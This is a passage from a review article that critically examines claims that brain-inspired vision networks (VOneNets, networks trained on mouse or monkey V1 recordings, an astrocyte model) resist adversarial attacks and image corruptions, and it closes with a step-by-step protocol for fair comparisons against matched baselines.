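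They also left out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly, and they suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the VOneNets' robustness. That is possible, but AutoAttack also gave unreliable results on Su and Kempe's noisy networks, so its failure on a VOneNet is little evidence either way. Leaving out the VOneNets removed some of the models most likely to support a link between V1 and robustness.

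### Robust networks that disagree with people

If robustness came from seeing as people do, highly robust networks should classify images much as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with 1,008 images to which two adversarially trained networks assigned different labels with high confidence. The images were made by searching for inputs to an image generator that produced such disagreements, for example a picture that one network classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

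Each of the four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on its own images, which is close to chance. When two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches the person, so their average has to be 50%. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks match people poorly, but they do show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others.

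A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some of people's category boundaries, but considerably fewer than people share with each other.

### Training on recordings from mice

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried to make a network more robust by making it more like mouse V1. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at once. Most photographs appeared only once, so the recordings were noisy. To reduce the noise, the researchers fitted a three-layer CNN to the recordings and used its predicted responses instead of the recorded ones.

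They then trained a ResNet18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and to match the mouse's pairwise similarities. For each pair of photographs, the loss was

classification loss + α · [ arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse) ]²

S is the similarity of the responses to the two photographs, from −1 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The arctanh function stretches the ends of that range, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than one between 0.10 and 0.15. Training selected which of five layers to match, usually an early one.

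At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the network trained on mouse data was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Li and colleagues also ran controls using similarities from a layer of an ordinary VGG19 and the mouse similarities in shuffled order. Both controls improved accuracy on noisy images, but by less than the mouse data did. Similarities calculated directly from the noisy recordings also helped less.

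They attacked the networks with white-box methods and recorded the median size of the smallest perturbation that caused an error:

| Similarities used in training | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled data gave about half the gain of the real data, even though shuffling removes the information about which photographs the mouse's neurons treated as similar. Much of the gain therefore came from adding a constraint of this kind, regardless of its content. The total gain was also small. Even with the real mouse data, a change of less than one 8-bit step per pixel usually fooled the network. An adversarially trained network withstood a change of 0.029 per pixel, more than eight times as much.

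### Training on recordings from monkeys

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques. They trained a VGG-19 to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet pictures and, using the same early layers, to predict how the monkeys' neurons would respond to them. As in the mouse study, the target responses came from a network fitted to the recordings.

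The resulting network was more accurate than an ordinary VGG-19 on 9 of 14 corruptions, despite never training on corrupted images. It improved on noise, blur and digital distortions, but not on weather effects such as fog. VOneNet had a similar pattern. When Safarani and colleagues shuffled the neural responses across images, the benefit disappeared. They also varied the balance between the two tasks and found that networks that predicted V1 better tended to be more robust, even after controlling for accuracy on clean images.

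Another of their controls shows how robustness can pass from one system to another through responses to clean images. They trained a network on corrupted images, froze its early layers, and fitted a simple readout to predict the monkeys' responses from those layers. They then trained a new network to classify clean images and match those predictions. The new network became nearly as robust to corruptions as the first, without seeing any corrupted images. Its robustness presumably came from the first network's training on corrupted images rather than from the monkeys.

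The same approach might work better with areas beyond V1, as both groups suggested. In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match successive areas of the human visual system. Matching later areas had produced larger gains in adversarial robustness. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so those gains are hard to compare with the ones from mouse or monkey V1.

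### Similarities calculated from pixels

The shuffled control uses targets unrelated to the images, so it can't show whether the network needs neural data or only a sensible measure of which images are alike. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, 2024) tested this directly. They noticed that the mouse similarities were closely correlated (0.83) with a much simpler measure, the similarity between the images' pixels.

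They kept Li and colleagues' loss but replaced the similarities between the mouse's neural responses with targets based on pixel similarity. The target was 1 for two images with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for a pair below −0.8, and 0 for everything in between. The network thus learned to respond alike to near-copies and to treat most other pairs as unrelated.

Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on mouse data, both to Gaussian noise and to two black-box attacks. One attack transferred FGSM images from another network, and the other searched for the nearest misclassified image using only the network's outputs. Both kinds of network failed about equally against SimBA, a third black-box attack. Using the raw pixel similarities without the 0.8 threshold worked less well and gave no protection against the transferred images.

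Attias and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, and they chose the pixel rule's threshold partly for robustness, which favored the rule. But the mouse recordings offered no advantage in any of these comparisons. If a rule with one threshold can replace recordings from thousands of neurons, the recordings probably contributed something simple.

### Mouse eyesight as an explanation

A preference for coarse detail is one candidate for that simple contribution. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) ran new attacks on the networks trained on mouse and monkey data. This time the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, which usually takes a larger perturbation than causing any error at all. Half the attacks succeeded at an L∞ limit of 2.89/255 for the mouse-trained network and 1.25/255 for its baseline.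 The corresponding limits were 2.46/255 for the monkey-trained network and 1.84/255 for its baseline.

They then made hybrid pictures that combined the coarse shapes of one image with the fine detail of another, and varied the cut-off between the two. The mouse-trained network began to favour the coarse image at a lower cut-off than its baseline did (0.37 compared with 0.53, on a scale where 1 is the finest detail the image can hold). The monkey-trained network also switched at a lower cut-off than its baseline, but the difference was smaller (0.38 compared with 0.43).

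This fits what the animals can see. V1 neurons in mice respond most strongly to about 2.7 cycles of light and dark stripes across an image of the size used in the experiment, while those in monkeys respond most strongly to about 16. Mouse recordings may therefore make a network more robust largely because mice have blurry vision. When Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary ResNet18, the network also became more robust to corruptions and attacks, but too much blur lowered its accuracy on corrupted images again.

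Blur is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Safarani and colleagues gave noisy images the same mix of coarse and fine detail that their monkey-trained network preserved, but these images still contained more background noise than the network's own reconstructions. Shao and colleagues found that matching networks to later human visual areas also made them favour coarser detail, but training ordinary networks to have the same preference did not make them more robust to attack, which conflicts with the blur result. The experiments differed in their networks and training, and Li and colleagues found that frequency explained less on ImageNet than on small CIFAR-10 images. A preference for coarse detail may explain most of the gain from mouse V1 but little of the gain from later human areas.

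### Robust training can make networks more brain-like

Making a network more robust can also make it more similar to the brain. An adversarially trained network learns to ignore fine patterns that an attacker could exploit, and few V1 neurons in monkeys respond to very fine patterns. Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training moved networks' preferences for fine and coarse detail closer to those of macaque V1, even though the training used no neural data.

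The effect can be large enough for a network to outperform a model designed to imitate V1. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compared how well several versions of AlexNet predicted the responses of V2 neurons in monkeys. For the neurons that behaved most like V1 cells, an adversarially trained AlexNet was one of the two best models, ahead of both a VOneNet and a hand-built model of V1.

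Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, found the same direction of cause in a different property. As a film plays, a layer's activity traces a path through a space with one axis per unit. If rₜ is the activity for frame t, the step between frames is vₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the angle between consecutive steps:

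cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of 0°, and repeating the last step predicts that the next frame will be at (3, 0). A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90°, so repeating its first step would have wrongly put the third frame at (2, 0). Earlier experiments had found that the paths of natural films are straighter in the brain than in the pixels, by about 30° in human perception and 10° in monkey V1. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain learns to predict what it will see next.

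Toosi and Issa tested ResNet50s trained only on still photographs. Averaged over eleven short films, a standard network made the path of the frames about 4° more curved than in the pixels. An adversarially trained network made it 16° straighter, and one trained with Gaussian noise made it 14° straighter. Both kinds of training also improved the prediction of V1 responses. A network can therefore acquire this brain-like straightening without being trained to predict anything and without any data from brains.

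Their results also show that a network can predict V1 better than another and still be less accurate under attack. Under a small L2 attack, the noise-trained network was only 22% accurate, compared with 52% for the standard network, which predicted V1 less well. The noise-trained network lost little accuracy to the attack, but its accuracy on clean images was just 24%. VOneNet is robust to small attacks even though it didn't straighten the films beyond its front end, so a network doesn't need straight paths to resist small attacks.

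Toosi and Issa found that the robust networks lost their advantage in later visual areas, where they predicted responses less well, probably in part because they were worse at recognising objects. Even a network that matched those areas perfectly might not be more robust than an adversarially trained one, since Guo and colleagues found that individual IT neurons in a monkey were about as sensitive to attack as adversarially trained units.

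## Differences other than biology that can explain a robustness gap

A biologically inspired network usually differs from its baseline in more than the biological feature, and any of the other differences might explain why one is more robust. Gradient masking distorts only results under attack, but most of the differences described here can also distort results on corrupted images. Researchers can remove each difference with a control, usually one that takes little extra work.

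### Unequal clean accuracy

Take an invented example. Under some perturbation, model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 40% and model B's falls from 75% to 42%.

| | Model A | Model B | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 75% | −20 points |
| Accuracy when perturbed | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Points lost | 55 | 33 | 22 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 42% | 56% | 14 points |

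B's advantage in robustness is 2, 14 or 22 points, depending on the measure. All three figures are correct, but someone choosing a model for a car would probably prefer A, which is almost as accurate as B in bad conditions and much more accurate in good ones.

The share of accuracy kept is especially easy to misread. A model that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is 10% accurate with or without a perturbation, so it keeps all its accuracy. Random corruptions can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, write the change as

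clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy = h − r

where h is the share of images that go from right to wrong and r the share that go from wrong to right. Suppose h is 41% and r is 8% for model B. Its accuracy still falls by 33 points, but it was right both times on only 34% of images. It therefore kept 45% of its correct answers, not 56%, and most of its advantage over A is gone. B has more room for such lucky corrections because it starts with more errors.

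To control for clean accuracy, researchers can train ordinary networks of several sizes, plot their perturbed accuracy against their clean accuracy, and measure how far the new network lies above the curve. This distance is its *effective robustness*. For example, if ordinary networks with 75% clean accuracy usually score 30% under the perturbation, a new network with the same clean accuracy that scores 42% has an effective robustness of 12 points.

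### Filtering out fine detail

Any mechanism that pools neighbouring pixels weakens some perturbations by blurring them, whatever its biological justification. For example, if a filter replaces each pixel in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours, a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε shrinks to a third of its size, while a large shape hardly changes. The protection is limited, because a perturbation that brightens a whole patch is barely reduced. A suitable control puts a plain blur of similar strength in front of the baseline and lets the attacker compute gradients through it.

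The last section suggested that a preference for coarse detail explains much of the robustness gained from mouse recordings but little of that gained from later human visual areas. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined the human case more closely in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks that each matched one of seven visual areas. They attacked each network and measured the spatial frequencies in the perturbation, because an attack limited to size ε concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

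Networks matched to later areas relied more on very coarse detail (below 3.5 cycles of light and dark across the image) and on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles, which people depend on to recognise objects. Across the seven networks and three controls, reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether these preferences caused the robustness. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the light and dark stripes at every frequency outside a chosen band. This forced an ordinary network to rely on the intact band.

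Making networks rely on the middle band lowered their robustness, despite the near-perfect correlation. Making them rely on both the middle and coarse bands also left them less robust than the baseline. A preference for coarse detail alone made them only slightly more robust, even though the preference shifted much more than in the brain-matched networks. So for the later human areas, a preference for particular frequencies is probably a side effect of whatever makes the networks robust. However, the manipulation changed the preferences of the whole network at once, while real visual areas contain neurons with many different preferences.

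### Noise that only one network trained with

Many biologically inspired networks train with noise while their baselines train on clean images. The noise may then explain the robustness gap, especially if the test also contains noise. On RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions, an ordinary small ResNet trained with Gaussian noise in half of each batch has 93.2% clean accuracy and averages 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C. However, Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test, according to a note on the leaderboard.

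Another network with the same architecture reached 86.6% when trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. Both match the 86.0% average of the burst-firing spiking network described earlier, although that network has a different architecture.

To remove this difference, researchers can give the baseline the same amount of noise, at the same stage of the network if possible, and then test both networks on corruptions that neither has seen. Dapello and colleagues did the first part by adding VOneNet's noise to an ordinary ResNet50. That experiment was needed to tell how much the V1 filters contributed.

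### Size, computation and tuning

A larger network, or one that makes several passes over the image, may be more accurate for that reason alone. Training choices can matter even more. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report errors on ImageNet-C for several ordinary networks, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
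|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older standard training | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 |

Modern training, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, cut ResNet-50's error by about 10 points on this scale, or roughly 8 percentage points of accuracy. The VOneBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the same benchmark by 1.2 percentage points. Anyone who adds a biological component and also updates the training could easily credit the component with a gain that came from the training.

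Pretraining on a large dataset can have the same effect, as *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also notes.

The choice of baseline also changes estimates of how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that adversarially trained models were on average 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, but 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture. Over a third of the 12.0-point gap therefore came from the architecture.

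Adversarially trained networks can differ in their training even within one study. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used four such networks to generate images, and one of them, a ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three. Differences in robustness among the four therefore can't be attributed to architecture alone.

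Matching the number of parameters, the computation per image and the training data removes most of the non-biological differences that could explain a robustness gap. Researchers also need to give each network the same number of hyperparameter tuning trials, because a new method often gets weeks of tuning while its baseline runs on default settings.

### Very small perturbations and very simple images

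A mechanism that makes a network slightly less sensitive can look impressive at a carefully chosen ε. For example, the median perturbations given in the last section are about 0.64/255 for the ordinary network, 0.87/255 for the one trained on mouse recordings and 7.4/255 for the adversarially trained one. At ε = 0.75/255, an attack would fool the ordinary network on more than half the images and the mouse-trained one on fewer than half. At 8/255, it would probably fool both on nearly every image, but the adversarially trained network on only a little over half. Plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero shows both results.

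Simple images can be just as misleading. Handwritten digits favour any network that rounds its input. In the extreme case, where every pixel is pure black or pure white, rounding removes any L∞ perturbation below 0.5. Researchers can control for this by rounding the baseline's input and by repeating the test on colour photographs.

### Four bio-inspired models against matched baselines

*Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) addressed several of these problems in a small benchmark. It compared each of four models with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of its own base network. The models were the retinal sampling network of Vuyyuru and colleagues, the feedback network CNN-F, the network trained on mouse recordings, and VOneNet. VOneNet classified images from ImageNet, and the others classified images from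 CIFAR-10.

Every model was attacked with Auto-PGD at L∞ limits from 0.25/255 to 8/255, and the attacks were adapted for models that might mask their gradients. Robust accuracy was at least 3% lower than the models' designers had reported, with CNN-F among the most affected. At small limits, the bio-inspired models were about as robust as the adversarially trained ones, and sometimes more so, while losing less clean accuracy. At 4/255 and 8/255, the bio-inspired models were less robust.

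Each table cell lists accuracy on corrupted images for the ordinary network, the network adversarially trained at ε = 4/255, and the bio-inspired model, in that order.

| Model | Mean of 15 corruptions (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Fog (%) | Low contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 66.9 / 75.4 / 75.5 | 39.5 / 79.4 / 46.8 | 81.4 / 60.0 / 80.6 | 66.5 / 44.5 / 68.1 |
| CNN-F | 67.5 / 76.9 / 77.9 | 42.8 / 81.4 / 56.7 | 80.1 / 62.3 / 89.5 | 59.9 / 47.4 / 90.1 |
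| Mouse recordings | 72.3 / 80.0 / 70.6 | 41.3 / 84.0 / 66.4 | 88.3 / 64.9 / 71.6 | 75.2 / 49.6 / 62.1 |
| VOneNet | 38.1 / 31.1 / 38.2 | 31.1 / 28.0 / 33.2 | 43.4 / 7.0 / 30.4 | 36.0 / 8.4 / 27.5 |

VOneNet's mean is almost identical to its baseline's, but it did better on eight corruptions and worse on seven. It gained 13 points on pixelated images and lost 13 in fog. The mouse-trained network gained 25 points on Gaussian noise but lost 17 in fog and 16 on motion blur, so its mean fell slightly. Both models would have looked more robust on a benchmark with more kinds of noise and fewer kinds of weather.

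Machiraju and colleagues conclude that bio-inspired models beat adversarially trained ones on common corruptions. Their mean scores clearly support this only for VOneNet. CNN-F leads the adversarially trained models by one point, retinal sampling ties with them, and the mouse-trained network is nine points behind.

They also credit bio-inspired models with excellent performance in fog and at low contrast. That is fair relative to adversarial training, which does very badly on both, but only CNN-F clearly improved on the ordinary networks in both conditions. Its 30-point gain at low contrast should be compared with that from ordinary contrast normalisation, a simple control that might have much the same effect.

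To explain the results, Machiraju and colleagues removed fine detail from the test images and then gradually restored it. The adversarially trained networks were the most accurate when the images had only coarse detail. The bio-inspired models gained most when medium detail returned, and the ordinary networks gained more than the others from the finest detail. The researchers propose that relying on a mix of coarse and medium detail protects the bio-inspired models against both attacks and corruptions. Fog and low contrast mostly alter coarse detail, which could explain why networks that depend on it do badly on those corruptions.

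This is a plausible account of the adversarially trained networks' failures, but the analysis measures what each model relies on without changing it. Shao and colleagues' later experiment is a reason for caution. They also found that medium detail went along with robustness, but training networks to rely on it made them easier to attack. The two groups defined their bands differently and studied different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

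None of the ordinary baselines in the benchmark were trained with modern data augmentation. They averaged 67% to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while the RobustBench networks trained with noise or AugMix averaged 85% to 87%, well above all three bio-inspired models tested on CIFAR-10. The baselines and the RobustBench networks have different base networks, and their scores may be averaged over different corruption severities, but a gap that large suggests the baselines were weak.

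### What the strongest ordinary models achieve

Adversarially trained models have improved greatly since most of the biologically inspired defences appeared. Bunzel's survey lists the leading ImageNet model as having 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. VOneNet scored 51.1% under PGD attacks with L∞ limits at most a quarter as large. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% clean accuracy and 44.8% under attack at 8/255. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, the leading model has 95.5% clean accuracy and 87.3% under attack. The newest model in the survey dates from 2024, so the best results possible now are at least this good.

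Large pretrained models are the strongest baselines for robustness to corruptions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with about 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabeled images. With a simple classifier on top, it reached 88.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet and a corruption error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor and 76.7 for the ResNet-50 with older training. Li, Klein and colleagues found that web images contain similar corruptions, so part of this advantage comes from training on them. These figures also don't measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

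Anyone who claims that robustness requires biological mechanisms has to explain how some models became robust without them. A small biological model can still be interesting if it doesn't outperform a network with 7 billion parameters.

### An audit of a neuron-astrocyte network

*The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the boldest recent claims. It reports that simulated neurons and astrocytes make a vision transformer far more robust to noise, and that such architectures "decisively outperform classical deep learning". Astrocytes are non-neuronal brain cells that respond to neurons' activity and can strengthen the connections between neurons.

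The simulated network processes each image before an ordinary classifier sees it:

1. A threshold turns the image black and white, and the image fills a grid of 81 by 81 pixels.
2. Each pixel drives one spiking neuron, which has connections mostly to nearby neurons.
3. Each of 400 astrocytes monitors a patch of 5 by 5 neurons. If enough of them fire together, the astrocyte's calcium level rises and it strengthens their connections.
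4. The neurons' firing rates form a new picture, which shrinks to 28 by 28 pixels for the classifier.

A stray pixel gets much less support from its neighbours than a pen stroke does. The network also stores patterns from each training image after one exposure, so it can favour familiar shapes.

The main tests used handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, all in pure black and white, with 7,500 training images and 2,500 test images. The eight-layer vision transformer was trained from scratch on those 7,500 images, which is very few for this kind of model. Tsybina and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer was modest and that the results may not transfer to colour photographs.

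A transformer and its astrocyte version were tested on impulse noise, which flips a random share of the pixels, after three kinds of training. After training on clean images, the transformer's accuracy on digits fell to about 43% when noise flipped 30% of the pixels, while the astrocyte version's stayed at about 93%. When noise flipped 20% of the pixels in every training image, the astrocyte version kept about 90% accuracy with 35% of the test pixels flipped. When training and test images both had 35% of their pixels flipped, the transformer scored 58% and the astrocyte version 90%. The astrocyte version's advantage is therefore large on these images, and the transformer's lack of training on noisy images doesn't explain it.

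The highest figure, 97%, comes from a "situation-based" version whose memory contained only five of the ten digits. Tsybina and colleagues tested it on 1,250 images of just those five, while the baselines had to classify all ten. A memory that pulls every image towards the five stored digits would do well on them and perhaps badly on the rest. A fair comparison would test the baselines on the same 1,250 images and limit their answers to the same five digits.

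Tsybina and colleagues also tested three ordinary denoising filters as controls, which many studies don't do. One was a median filter, which sets each pixel of a black-and-white image to the majority value in the 5 by 5 patch around it. But they paired the filters only with a small CNN, not with the transformer. They also didn't train that CNN on filtered images, whereas they trained the classifier in the best astrocyte versions on images that the astrocyte network had already processed.

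Even so, after training on clean images, the filtered CNN performed about as well as the astrocyte CNNs up to 35% noise. After training with 20% noise, it scored 88% when 35% of the test pixels were flipped, while the better astrocyte CNN scored about 78%. The unrestricted astrocyte transformer scored about 90%, only two points more than the filtered CNN, which has a weaker classifier. Without a control transformer trained and tested on filtered images, the claim that classical filters can't replicate the effect has little support.

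Higher image resolution could also have helped the astrocyte network and the filters. Tsybina and colleagues added the noise after enlarging the test images, so each original pixel became a block of about eight or nine pixels, each with its own noise. Taking a majority vote over nine copies would reduce the share of flipped pixels from 20% to about 2%, or from 35% to about 17%. The astrocyte network and apparently the filters worked on these enlarged images, but the plain classifiers took images of 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers don't specify in their methods section how they shrank the images, which affects how much noise the plain classifiers received.

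The claim about learning from few examples has a similar weakness. With 750 training images per digit, the plain CNN stayed below 20% accuracy on test images that each had 15% of their pixels flipped. The same amount of training gave over 96% accuracy on clean test images, so the CNN had learned the digits and failed because of the noise.

Occlusion provides better evidence for the astrocytes, because a filter can't identify which of two overlapping digits is the target. When a second digit covered half the image area and the training images varied most in size, the unrestricted version raised the transformer's accuracy from 68% to 74% and the CNN's from 55% to 72%. The situation-based version reached 87% with either classifier, again on only five digits.

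### A fair comparison, step by step

A test that separates a biological mechanism from the other differences could run as follows:

1. Before training anything, write down the perturbations, the range of ε and the measure that will decide the result. This prevents the choice among 2, 14 and 22 points from happening afterwards.

2. Build three networks with the same architecture, parameter count and computation per image. One has the full mechanism, one is ordinary, and one has a version of the mechanism without its biological detail. For a V1 front end, that could be a wavelet filter, and for brain recordings, similarities calculated from pixels. For an astrocyte network, it could be a median filter.

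3. Give all three the same data, pretraining, augmentation and noise, and the same number of attempts at tuning on images kept apart from the test.

4. Train each network again with adversarial training. If the mechanism helps only without it, engineers have little reason to use it. If the gains add up, the mechanism is useful even if it is weak by itself.

5. Add ordinary networks of several sizes, so that readers can compare models at equal clean accuracy.

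6. Report every corruption separately, and include some that played no part in designing the mechanism. RobustBench added a second set of ImageNet corruptions in 2022, partly to check for models that had overfitted to ImageNet-C.

7. Attack at every ε from zero until accuracy reaches zero. AutoAttack is still the usual starting point, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but *RobustBench* (2020) also encourages attacks adapted to the model where AutoAttack may be unreliable. The lowest accuracy counts.

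8. Train each network at least five times from different random starts, and compare the networks image by image. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, only the biological network gets 80 right and only the baseline gets 50 right. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about √(80 + 50)/1,000, or 1.1 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would roughly double that error if both networks were about 50% accurate.

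9. Repeat the whole comparison on colour photographs, ideally at the scale of ImageNet.

If a network with the full mechanism is more robust than an ordinary network but no more robust than a version without the biological detail, something other than the biology caused the gain.
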